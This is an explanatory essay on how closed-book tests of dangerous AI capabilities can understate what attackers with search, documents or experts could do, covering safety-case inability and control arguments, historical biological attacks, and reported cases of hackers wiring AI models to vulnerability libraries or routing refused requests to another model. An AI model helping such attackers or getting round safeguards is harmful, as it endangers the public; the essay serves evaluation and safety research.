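# Closed-book tests of dangerous AI capabilities when attackers can look things up

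## Closed-book tests and the argument that a model is not capable enough

AI developers and government institutes test language models for abilities that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. In many of these tests, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. A typical question describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the likely cause. Someone using the same model at home can search online for the problem, find the paper that first described the procedure, paste its methods section into the chat and ask again. With that text available, the model may well correctly answer a question it got wrong on the test.

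In a closed-book test, the model has no search, documents or outside help and must rely on what it learned in training. In an open-book test, the model, or a person using it, may consult references such as the web, papers or manuals. Some tests fall between the two. Evaluators may put an agent (a model that software allows to act over many steps, for instance by running commands) on a machine that has no internet connection but still has its operating system's manual pages. A biology question may include much of the text of the paper it comes from. So for any test, it helps to ask which references a real attacker would have that the model lacked.

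A closed-book test gives a standalone model score, which is the score a model gets on a task with no human working alongside it. It does not estimate uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the resources they would have anyway. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group, usually an internet-only control, whose members may use the web but no AI model.

### Four resources a test can remove

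Search lets a model find the specific source of something it only vaguely recalls, as well as material published after its training ended. Evaluators have a legitimate reason to switch search off, since a model with a browser may find the answer to a test item in an online write-up instead of solving it, a problem known as solution contamination.

Technical documentation supplies exact details, such as the syntax of a command, the settings of an instrument, or the behaviour of one version of a program. A model can be competent with a piece of software and still fail because it recalls an option incorrectly. In cyber testing, the most useful document is often the public description of a known flaw. Researchers therefore distinguish the one-day setting, in which they tell the agent about the vulnerability it must exploit, from the zero-day setting, in which they do not.

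Scientific papers describe methods with their quantities and conditions, and sometimes report what failed. Reviews also show which methods other laboratories were able to repeat.

Contact with experts is the hardest of the four to include in a test. An expert can look at a photograph of a failed experiment or an error log and say what went wrong, or warn that a published method leaves out a step everybody in the field knows. A browser does not give a model this kind of help, so even an open-book test can leave out something a well-connected attacker has.

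### Safety cases and inability arguments

A model's failure on a test usually serves as evidence in a larger argument. In nuclear power, aviation and rail, companies write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the practice to AI and sorted the arguments into four categories. Inability arguments rely on the model being incapable of causing the harm, even without safeguards. Control arguments rely on restrictions such as monitoring and filters. Trustworthiness arguments rely on the model behaving well although it could do damage, and deference arguments rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

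The simplest argument that a model is safe is inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary from the British government body that tests advanced models, describes this as the argument people make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The argument must hold without safeguards, so evaluators have to test models without them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an outside team's tests of several variants of OpenAI's latest flagship model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards.

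*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument begins with the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down, claim by claim, to test scores.

The first stop is a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example the attacker is a "technical non-expert", say a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure. Developers concentrate on the easiest scenarios of this sort, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They then have to show that the model cannot raise the analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone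 with one to three years of professional experience. (Goemans and colleagues reserve the word "uplift" for such a jump between tiers, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

Breaking into a real power company would be the threat task, the harmful task that a real attacker would have to carry out. Developers cannot responsibly run that as a test, so they choose proxy tasks, which they can run safely, and use the results to infer performance on the threat task. The template has two suites of proxy tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are hacking exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag, in a target system. Each suite has score thresholds that correspond to the tiers of attacker.

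The next step in the chain is the evaluation setting. The model may work through the suite automatically, with or without hints from a human, or people may attempt the tasks with the model's help. The chain ends with a result, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite. The developer must accompany the result with evidence of good elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, agent software or further training.

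These levels are linked mostly by what Goemans and colleagues call substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. The template does this twice, first replacing "the model cannot help this attacker find vulnerabilities in infrastructure" with "the model cannot do the discovery tasks", and then replacing that with "the model scored below the threshold in this setting". Each replacement depends on a side-claim, which the developer has to defend separately. In the vulnerability discovery example, the side-claim is that both the task suite and the evaluation conditions are representative of the real world.

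A closed-book test may not support the second half of that side-claim. Even if the CTF tasks matched an attacker's work exactly, a model that cannot open the software's manual during the test might fail the test but succeed in a real attack. The inference from failure in the test to failure in an attack may still hold, for instance if no manual would have helped, but the developer has to show that.

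### Where the template already calls for references

Goemans and colleagues do not discuss closed-book testing as such. Their requirements nonetheless come close to ruling it out, in two places.

One is elicitation, for which the template's most demanding standard involves giving the model tools (the example is a web browser), agent software and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). The template calls for less effort when attackers are less sophisticated, but its definitions weigh against treating this as permission to test closed-book when the attacker is a novice. It defines elicitation as inadequate when it falls short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably manage, and its definition of a realistic setting includes internet access among the things a model may have in use. Few novices can fine-tune a model, but practically all of them can use a search engine,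 and pasting a web page into a chat takes no sophistication.

The threshold is also based on open-book performance. To set it, evaluators need to know how a non-expert and an apprentice "relying solely on internet search" would do on the same tasks. Comparing a model's closed-book score with that threshold biases the result toward declaring the model safe, because only the people could look things up.

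Suppose, for illustration, that apprentices solve 20 of 50 tasks with a search engine and 12 without one, while a model solves 24 with documentation and 15 from memory. The usual shortcut compares the model's 15 with the apprentices' 20, so the model appears less capable. Under matched conditions, the model does better both times, 24 to 20 with references and 15 to 12 without. None of these comparisons measures what the data analyst could do with the model and the web together, which is what the risk model is about.

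The same gap appears in the proxy tasks that Clymer and colleagues give as examples. For a model that might acquire resources on its own, the task is to set up an online work account with a browser. For one that might break into a laboratory's servers, it is to identify weaknesses "given a list of relevant information". For terrorists seeking a bioweapon, it is to score above 50% on a set of questions, with no mention of references. These tasks are illustrations, and an evaluator could run the question set open-book. But it is also easy to run closed-book, and a developer who does so implicitly assumes that the terrorist will not look anything up.

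### Which models still need an inability argument

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments, explicit or implicit. The leading developers have since stopped using these arguments for some biological risks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background who tried to develop biological weapons. In its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI similarly said it had decided to treat the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

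The safety arguments for the newest models rest on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, that is a control argument. OpenAI's argument on cybersecurity has also shifted to safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, so nobody could credibly fill in the 2024 cyber template for those two models.

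Inability arguments now concern higher danger thresholds. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. The second judgement is an inability claim, and the evidence for it has weakened. In a report covered by the Florida radio station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain". When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous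 models".

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new wording. Under the old wording, Anthropic probably could not have argued that its models were not capable enough.

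The evidence at this level now also includes tests in which the model could consult the literature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on open-ended problems, one of them about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants on that problem, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small variations. Such failures are better evidence of a limit than a wrong answer from memory would be. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have counted as crossing it. OpenAI may be relying on a similar claim about its Critical level, since its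 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

The argument is stronger for weaker models. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though again with uncertainty. The AI Security Institute considers its template good enough for systems of low capability and says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. References might improve a model's performance, which leaves little margin of safety if the model scored just below the threshold and more if it failed even easy versions of the task.

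Safety cases for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, depend most on inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot meet it. Users can remove the safeguards, train the model further and connect it to any search tool. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after a mistake. An evaluator who tests the model without a search tool is testing a weaker system than the one users can build.

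A developer may keep hazardous text out of a model's training data, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards. A closed-book test is the right way to check whether the removal worked. But it is weak evidence that the model is incapable, because it withholds the same text that the developer removed, and an attacker may be able to find that text and paste it in. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that fails at parts of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt. How much it would pick up has to be measured, and surely varies by task. To claim that such a model is incapable, the developer has to test it again with the text supplied.

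## What real attackers have looked up and whom they have asked

Testing a model with reference material makes sense only if attackers have such material and use it. Records of recent cyberattacks leave little doubt that they do. There is much less evidence about biological and chemical attackers. Some read up on weapons and some had scientific training, but there is little sign that any got advice from an outside expert. The best-documented group had trained members, money and probably some relevant literature, but its biological attacks failed.

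### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive non-state one yet found. The paper draws on a 2011 study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row.

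Members were willing to do research, though some of it was misguided. Several travelled to an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. The cult may have had a better source for its work on anthrax. It had only a harmless vaccine strain, and two members told the interviewers that the plan was to make it lethal by "genetic engineering". Other analysts had dismissed this as science fiction, but Danzig's team pointed out that Russian scientists had published a paper on similar work in 1989. The link between that paper and the cult is speculative, and Bleek thinks the task was almost certainly beyond the cult's members anyway.

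The cult also had trained members. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The vaccine strain probably came through a personal contact. A 2010 genetic analysis showed that the cult's material closely matched a strain held at the programme head's old university, and Danzig's team suspects that someone there gave it to him.

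Despite all this, the biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium it worked on, and Bleek expects that it would have failed at several later stages if it had. He attributes much of the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from a text. The head of the programme had trained on viruses and lacked this skill with bacteria. Carelessness also contributed. In an early project, the cult tested its product on mice, saw no clear effect and went ahead with the attack. An experienced microbiologist could have told the members that their product was useless, but Bleek mentions no such adviser.

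The cult deliberately avoided some sources of help. It ran a hospital and could plausibly have ordered bacteria from a commercial collection, but presumably feared that investigators would trace the order. Asking a specialist carries a similar risk, so a language model might be most useful to an attacker as a substitute for an expert he is afraid to consult.

The cult had more success with chemistry. It made the nerve agent sarin and used it several times, including on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where it killed at least 12 people. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a person with the right training can "follow the recipe" for chemical weapons. If he is right, written sources help a trained chemist more than a trained biologist, and a closed-book test probably leaves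 out more of what matters in chemistry.

### An insider and a reader of Wikipedia

In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* names Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, as the sole attacker. The evidence concerns his access and habits more than his reading. The exhibits in the department's *Amerithrax Documents* include a flask of anthrax, a page from his lab notebook and a chart of the hours he spent in the lab at night.

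According to the government, Ivins had spent his career acquiring the practical skill that Aum lacked. He had learned whatever he took from the literature as part of his job, and investigators found no accomplice. There is no record of failures comparable to Aum's. A model's closed-book or open-book test scores have little bearing on an attacker like this, because he did not need answers from a model or anyone else.

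No court tested that account, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The investigation was thorough. According to Harvard National Security Journal (2010), agents conducted 9,100 interviews on six continents and traced every scientist who had access to Ivins's supply. But investigators had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) devotes a section to clearing him.

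Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, had no apparent expertise in biology. His manifesto nonetheless recommended biological weapons, while warning that the work was difficult and dangerous. Bleek found its discussion of anthrax surprisingly sober. Breivik had copied much of the manifesto from other people, and at least one passage on anthrax came from Wikipedia. No evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or could have produced it. His case confirms that a lone novice will look things up, but it cannot show how far the reading would have taken him, since he does not seem to have tried.

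### Hackers who use AI models

Cyber cases are easier to reconstruct, because AI companies can read the conversations of the people they ban and regularly publish what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one group of Chinese-language operators who asked ChatGPT how to install and use free scanning tools. They also looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. OpenAI found that attackers were mostly adding AI to routines they already had, and it saw no evidence that its models had given the hackers abilities beyond what public sources offered. This judgement about uplift takes into account what attackers can look up, and it applies to the models of 2025.

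By 2026 some attackers were building reference libraries for their models. The clearest example comes from *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google's threat intelligence group published in May. Google saw attackers experiment with a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities. A Chinese bug-bounty platform, where people report security flaws, collected these vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2016. According to Google, a model with this material in its context approaches code more like an expert and can find flaws it might otherwise miss. Google does not quantify the improvement. An attacker who installs the plug-in gives the model reference material that it may not have had when evaluators tested it.

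Google also saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, use thousands of repetitive prompts to get a model to analyse entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and check sample exploits. Cyber testers call this the one-day setting. Other attackers paired agent software with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which let them test attacks before using them on anyone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. The most elaborate setup it describes belonged to a group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. They connected Claude to a decompiler, which turns finished software back into something like readable code. Claude could also consult the group's knowledge base and look up earlier exploits, and it tested its ideas on the group's own copies of the target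 product. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. This was zero-day work, so there were no public advisories on the flaws to look up, but Claude could still consult many other sources. An evaluator who withholds the description of a flaw therefore has no reason to withhold everything else.

Criminals and activists also had reference material. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, appear to have collected bug-bounty reports while preparing attacks on particular companies. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used a publicly available attack framework, compared findings from different AI models, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers no longer stand out by their technical skill but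 by how they orchestrate their operations. Scoring a model alone on a set of questions measures very little of that orchestration.

Some attackers now also have software look things up for them. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports on a system called exploit_agent, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that one framework exploited already patched flaws without human input. Vendors usually publish a description of a flaw when they patch it, so the framework probably had written material to work from.

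Attackers can also use other AI models, which the usual list of search, documentation, papers and experts leaves out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A model that fails at one step of an attack can still be useful for the rest if a second model handles that step, so anyone making an inability argument about a single model has to account for the other models attackers could use.

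### Scientists who already have a laboratory

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so the cases are better evidence of what skilled people use than of what attackers use.

One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about avian influenza, using the model's knowledge of the literature to plan and interpret experiments. The researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to two of its weaker models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for a laboratory with high-containment facilities. A third case involved a platform that served dozens of life scientists, whose developer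 set it up to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

These users had professional training, and at least some had a well-equipped laboratory, so a model answering alone from memory is a poor proxy for any of them.

### Resources by type of attacker

In the table, "supported" means that at least one case above or just below the table shows that this type of actor had the resource. "Assumed" means that none of these cases shows this, although it may be very likely.

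| Actor | Web search | Technical documentation | Scientific papers | Contact with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Supported: Breivik copied from Wikipedia | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed to be rare |
| Trained individual | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed: Ivins would have read them for his job | Not needed in the one case: Ivins was an expert himself |
| Criminal or extremist group | Supported: ShinyHunters affiliates searched public code and apps for passwords and keys | Supported: the same affiliates collected bug-bounty reports | Possible: Aum and the 1989 paper | Supported: Aum had trained members and probably a university contact |
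| State | Supported: a Russian espionage group gathered public information on its targets | Supported: APT45 analysed catalogued vulnerabilities | Supported, though intent is unclear: researchers in a state-backed toxin project cited journal articles | Supported: the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of scientists |

Experts can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing its purpose. Anthropic notes that most researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

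The top row matters most for inability arguments, which usually start with the least skilled attacker, but it is also among the rows that rest most on assumption. The assumption is safe for documentation, but it is much less clear what a novice would gain from a scientific paper or whether he could find an expert willing to talk to him.

### How far to trust these records

There are very few known biological cases. Writing about a decade after the anthrax letters, Bleek counted those letters and Aum's programme as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. Others could easily have escaped notice. In 1993, Japanese police collected samples after neighbours complained about a smell from one of Aum's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Somebody who read a few papers, tried to make a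 weapon at home, failed and gave up would probably leave no record.

The accounts of Aum depend on prisoners' memories. The head of the biological programme declined to be interviewed, and one member's description implies a production volume so large that Bleek suggests treating it sceptically. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's study.

The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. All three companies also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI benefits from finding that its models gave hackers nothing new, Google sells threat intelligence, and Anthropic uses its biological cases to argue for offering its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. These are good reasons to be cautious about their claims about uplift. They matter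 less for the question of which tools and documents the attackers had, because the companies have little to gain from inventing those details and their accounts broadly agree.

The companies' reports probably understate how much attackers look up. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what its banned users did outside its platform. For example, it would not see that a hacker had read a manual in another browser tab before asking ChatGPT a better question.

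## When a closed-book failure is evidence of inability

Because attackers can look things up, a model's failure from memory matters to a safety case only if the model would also have failed with an attacker's references. A closed-book test gives the same mark to failures that references would fix and failures they would not. A model that cannot work out why an experiment went wrong may do no better with ten papers in its prompt, but another may fail only because it misremembers the name of an enzyme, which an attacker could find in under a minute.

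### The proxy must be no harder than the threat task

An inability argument uses a model's failure on a proxy task as evidence that it would fail the threat task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that this inference requires success at the proxy to be necessary for success at the threat task. If a model could help carry out the attack and still fail the test, its failure does not show that it is safe. Loosely, the proxy must be no harder than the threat task. The template by Goemans and colleagues contains a similar condition.

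Most proxy tasks have much easier content than the real task. Answering a question about a virus, for example, is easier than growing one. But removing references makes the test harder in another respect. The easier content may more than make up for the missing references in a particular test, but the developer has to show that it does, because the model may lack the very detail the question demands and still be able to help with everything else. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a proxy gives no strong safety argument if there is an unanticipated alternative path to the dangerous task, and looking up a missing fact is a path that any evaluator can anticipate.

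Exam designers call this problem "construct-irrelevant difficulty". In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term for features of a test that lower people's scores but have nothing to do with the ability being tested. His example is a test of subject knowledge with so much demanding text that poor readers do badly. He adds that the reading is a fair part of the test if the test is meant to predict performance at something that also requires reading skill.

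A closed-book test is fair when the attacker couldn't look things up either. Someone who fears that the police monitor web searches might run an open-weight model on an offline computer, and a closed-book test would match his situation reasonably well. But the attackers on record, especially the hackers, mostly worked with references.

Philosophers have described the same mistake in research on what language models understand. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call the assumption that a model which fails a test of an ability must lack it "auxiliary oversight". They compare it to the case of a student who cannot solve a maths problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

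Researchers found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. An evaluator who compares a model working from memory with apprentices who have a search engine makes the same unfair comparison.

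Closed-book tests may understate the abilities of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. The study did not examine the effect of missing references, so the result may not transfer. If it does, it matters because developers are more likely to argue that their small models lack dangerous capabilities than to argue this of their flagships.

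### An invented example

In this invented example, a task needs five facts and one step of reasoning, and a model succeeds only if it gets all six right. The model recalls each fact with probability 0.6, finds each by search with probability 0.95, and reasons correctly with probability 0.8. If these chances are independent, it succeeds from memory with probability 0.6⁵ × 0.8, or about 6%. With search, it succeeds with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.8, or about 62%. An evaluator who ran only the closed-book test would see the model fail nearly every time.

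A model that remembers and searches as well as the previous one but gets the reasoning step right only 5% of the time would succeed in about 0.4% of closed-book attempts and 4% of open-book attempts. Its closed-book failure is evidence of inability, since it nearly always fails with references too.

Suppose an evaluator has one of these two models, does not know which, and thinks the two equally likely. She gives it one closed-book task and it fails. The strong reasoner fails such a task with probability 0.94 and the weak reasoner with probability 0.996. By Bayes' rule, her belief that she has the strong reasoner becomes

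0.5 × 0.938 / (0.5 × 0.938 + 0.5 × 0.996) ≈ 0.485.

Her belief has fallen only from 50% to about 48.5%, because either model was almost certain to fail. She would have learned much more from an open-book failure. The best test here gives the model all five facts in the prompt, so it only has to do the reasoning.

| Test (invented figures) | Strong reasoner succeeds | Weak reasoner succeeds | Belief in the strong reasoner after one failure |
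|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 6% | 0.4% | 48.5% |
| With search | 62% | 4% | 28% |
| With all five facts in the prompt | 80% | 5% | 17% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how failures change the odds that a model is capable. If a capable model succeeds with probability q₁ and an incapable one with probability q₀, then n independent failures multiply those odds by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. Kaur writes about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but the formula applies to any test that a model can pass or fail.

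How many failures an evaluator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs evidence that divides the odds by 100. In the invented example, that takes 77 closed-book failures in a row, but only five open-book failures.

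A large enough closed-book test could therefore settle the matter in principle. In practice, even 77 questions are too few, because test questions come in families and a model that fails one question in a family is likely to fail the others. Kaur applies a standard correction. With families of 25 questions and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, an evaluator needs about 3.4 times as many questions, or roughly 260 in this example. Closed-book tests seem especially prone to this problem because one gap in the training data can cause failures on every question about a topic. Repeating a question doesn't help much if the model never learned the fact.

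Adding references to a test does not automatically make it better at distinguishing strong reasoners from weak ones. If the references contain enough of the solution, even a weak reasoner will usually pass, and a failure could be bad luck. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed run of that procedure is stronger evidence of safety than five failed runs of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. An open-book test should therefore give the model what an attacker would have, but not the solution.

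Evaluators do not know these probabilities for real models, but they can estimate q₁ with what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the capability. For a closed-book test, they could take a model that reliably completes the tasks with references and rerun it without them. If it then passes only 6% of the time, a new model's failure under the same conditions is very weak evidence of inability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such control models but almost never report how often the test detects their capability. Reporting this rate would be one of the easier ways for a developer to improve an inability argument.

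### What the model can do and what it adds

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 62% of the time with search may add little to what an attacker could do with search alone. Suppose a person using the model and a search engine also succeeds 62% of the time. If the same person succeeds 8% of the time with search alone, the model's uplift is 54 percentage points. If they succeed 54% of the time with search alone, the uplift is only 8 points, even though the model's absolute capability is the same.

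*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift as a person's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. It suggests a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Here the ratio is nearly 8 for the weaker person and about 1.15 for the stronger one.

Ratios can mislead when the starting success rate is low, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as tenfold. But these are also the cases where a model might make a harmless person dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a rise from zero, which makes the ratio infinite, as a warning that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. Reporting both success rates along with the ratio makes sense.

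Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone, people with their usual tools, and people working with the model. A closed-book test covers only the first of these, and it tests the model without the tools the people have.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) includes an objection to this concern about references. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of their models' training data, then tested the models with such text supplied in the prompt. In a footnote, they say that a model is likely to offer "limited uplift" where attackers can give it a search tool, because people could use the search tool themselves. On this view, a closed-book failure is more reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who has to supply the missing facts did not get them from the model.

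The objection holds when finding the facts was the main obstacle and the attacker can do the rest. In the invented example, a person might find each fact as reliably as the model does and get the reasoning step right 70% of the time. That person would succeed about 54% of the time without the model, so the model would add little.

A model can greatly help an attacker who can look up the facts but cannot reason well about them. Someone who finds the facts as well without the model as with it, but reasons correctly only 10% of the time, succeeds about 8% of the time alone. With the model, that rises to 62%, entirely because of better reasoning.

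The objection also fails when the model is better at finding information. Someone who reasons as well as the model but finds each fact only 60% of the time, perhaps because he doesn't know what to search for, succeeds in about 6% of attempts. A model also helps when there is a lot to look up. The North Korean hackers who sent a model thousands of prompts about catalogued vulnerabilities could have read the public entries themselves, but presumably using the model was quicker.

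Even where the objection holds, it does not make the closed-book failure good evidence of inability. It is an argument for a different claim, that the model adds little to what attackers can already do. To support that claim, a developer needs to know how people perform with search alone, which a model's closed-book score does not measure. O'Brien and colleagues do not treat the footnote as settling the matter either, since they conclude that filtered models need additional safeguards against information supplied in the prompt.

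### When the failure still counts

A closed-book failure is still evidence of inability if the model lacks something the attacker could not look up, as with the weak reasoner or a task that depends on unpublished data. Evaluators should check whether this is the case, because it is easy to mistake a gap in knowledge for a gap in reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends separately testing any knowledge that a test requires but does not aim to measure, then adjusting the scores so that the model does not lose marks for lacking that knowledge. Supplying the facts in the prompt achieves much the same thing.

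Hands-on skill is a less clear case. A lack of it may well stop an attacker, as it probably would have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, but a written test hardly measures that skill. A developer who relies on this bottleneck needs evidence about laboratory work, and the model's failure on a written test adds little.

Another condition is a wide margin of safety, which Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring with component tasks and easier versions of the full task. The easier versions are important because a model can score very low on a long closed-book task and still have a dangerous open-book capability. On 50 tasks like the one in the example, the strong reasoner would solve about three from memory, well below a threshold of 20, but about 31 with search. Search multiplies the success rate by about 10 when a task needs five facts and by about 100 when it needs ten, provided that the model has the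 same chance with each fact.

Failure on a short task is stronger evidence of inability than failure on a long one. If the task needs only one fact, the strong reasoner succeeds 48% of the time from memory and the weak reasoner 3%. A single failure then lowers the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is a strong reasoner from 50% to about 35%, compared with 48.5% for the five-fact version. A model that keeps failing when there is so little to remember probably has a problem other than missing facts.

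Tools can also eliminate what looks like a wide margin. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With new agent software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The improvement came from better software, not from references as such, but an evaluator who saw the original 5% could reasonably have called it far below any threshold.

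The most direct evidence of inability comes from running the same tasks with and without references and showing that the references do not help, or do not help enough. The open-book score can be higher than the closed-book score, as long as it stays below the threshold. The weak reasoner improves tenfold with search and still fails 96% of the time.

Finding no statistically significant improvement is not enough either, because a small test can easily miss a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about uplift studies and recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance. The same method suits comparisons between closed-book and open-book scores. Only 31% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their test with a more realistic setting.

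Such a demonstration applies to one model with one set of references. A later model may be better at reading papers or choosing what to search for. The threshold also has to reflect how often an attacker can try. At 4% per attempt, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is lower if the model keeps making the same mistake. Repeated attempts are realistic for a hacker who can see immediately whether an exploit worked, but much less so for someone who needs weeks in a laboratory for each one.

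### Why a closed-book pass needs different caution

A model that completes a task from memory would almost certainly complete it with a manual available, so withholding references casts doubt only on failures. Barnett and Thiergart say that a success establishes a lower bound on what the model can do, but no failure establishes an upper bound. If evaluators withheld references, the model's true capability may be well above that lower bound.

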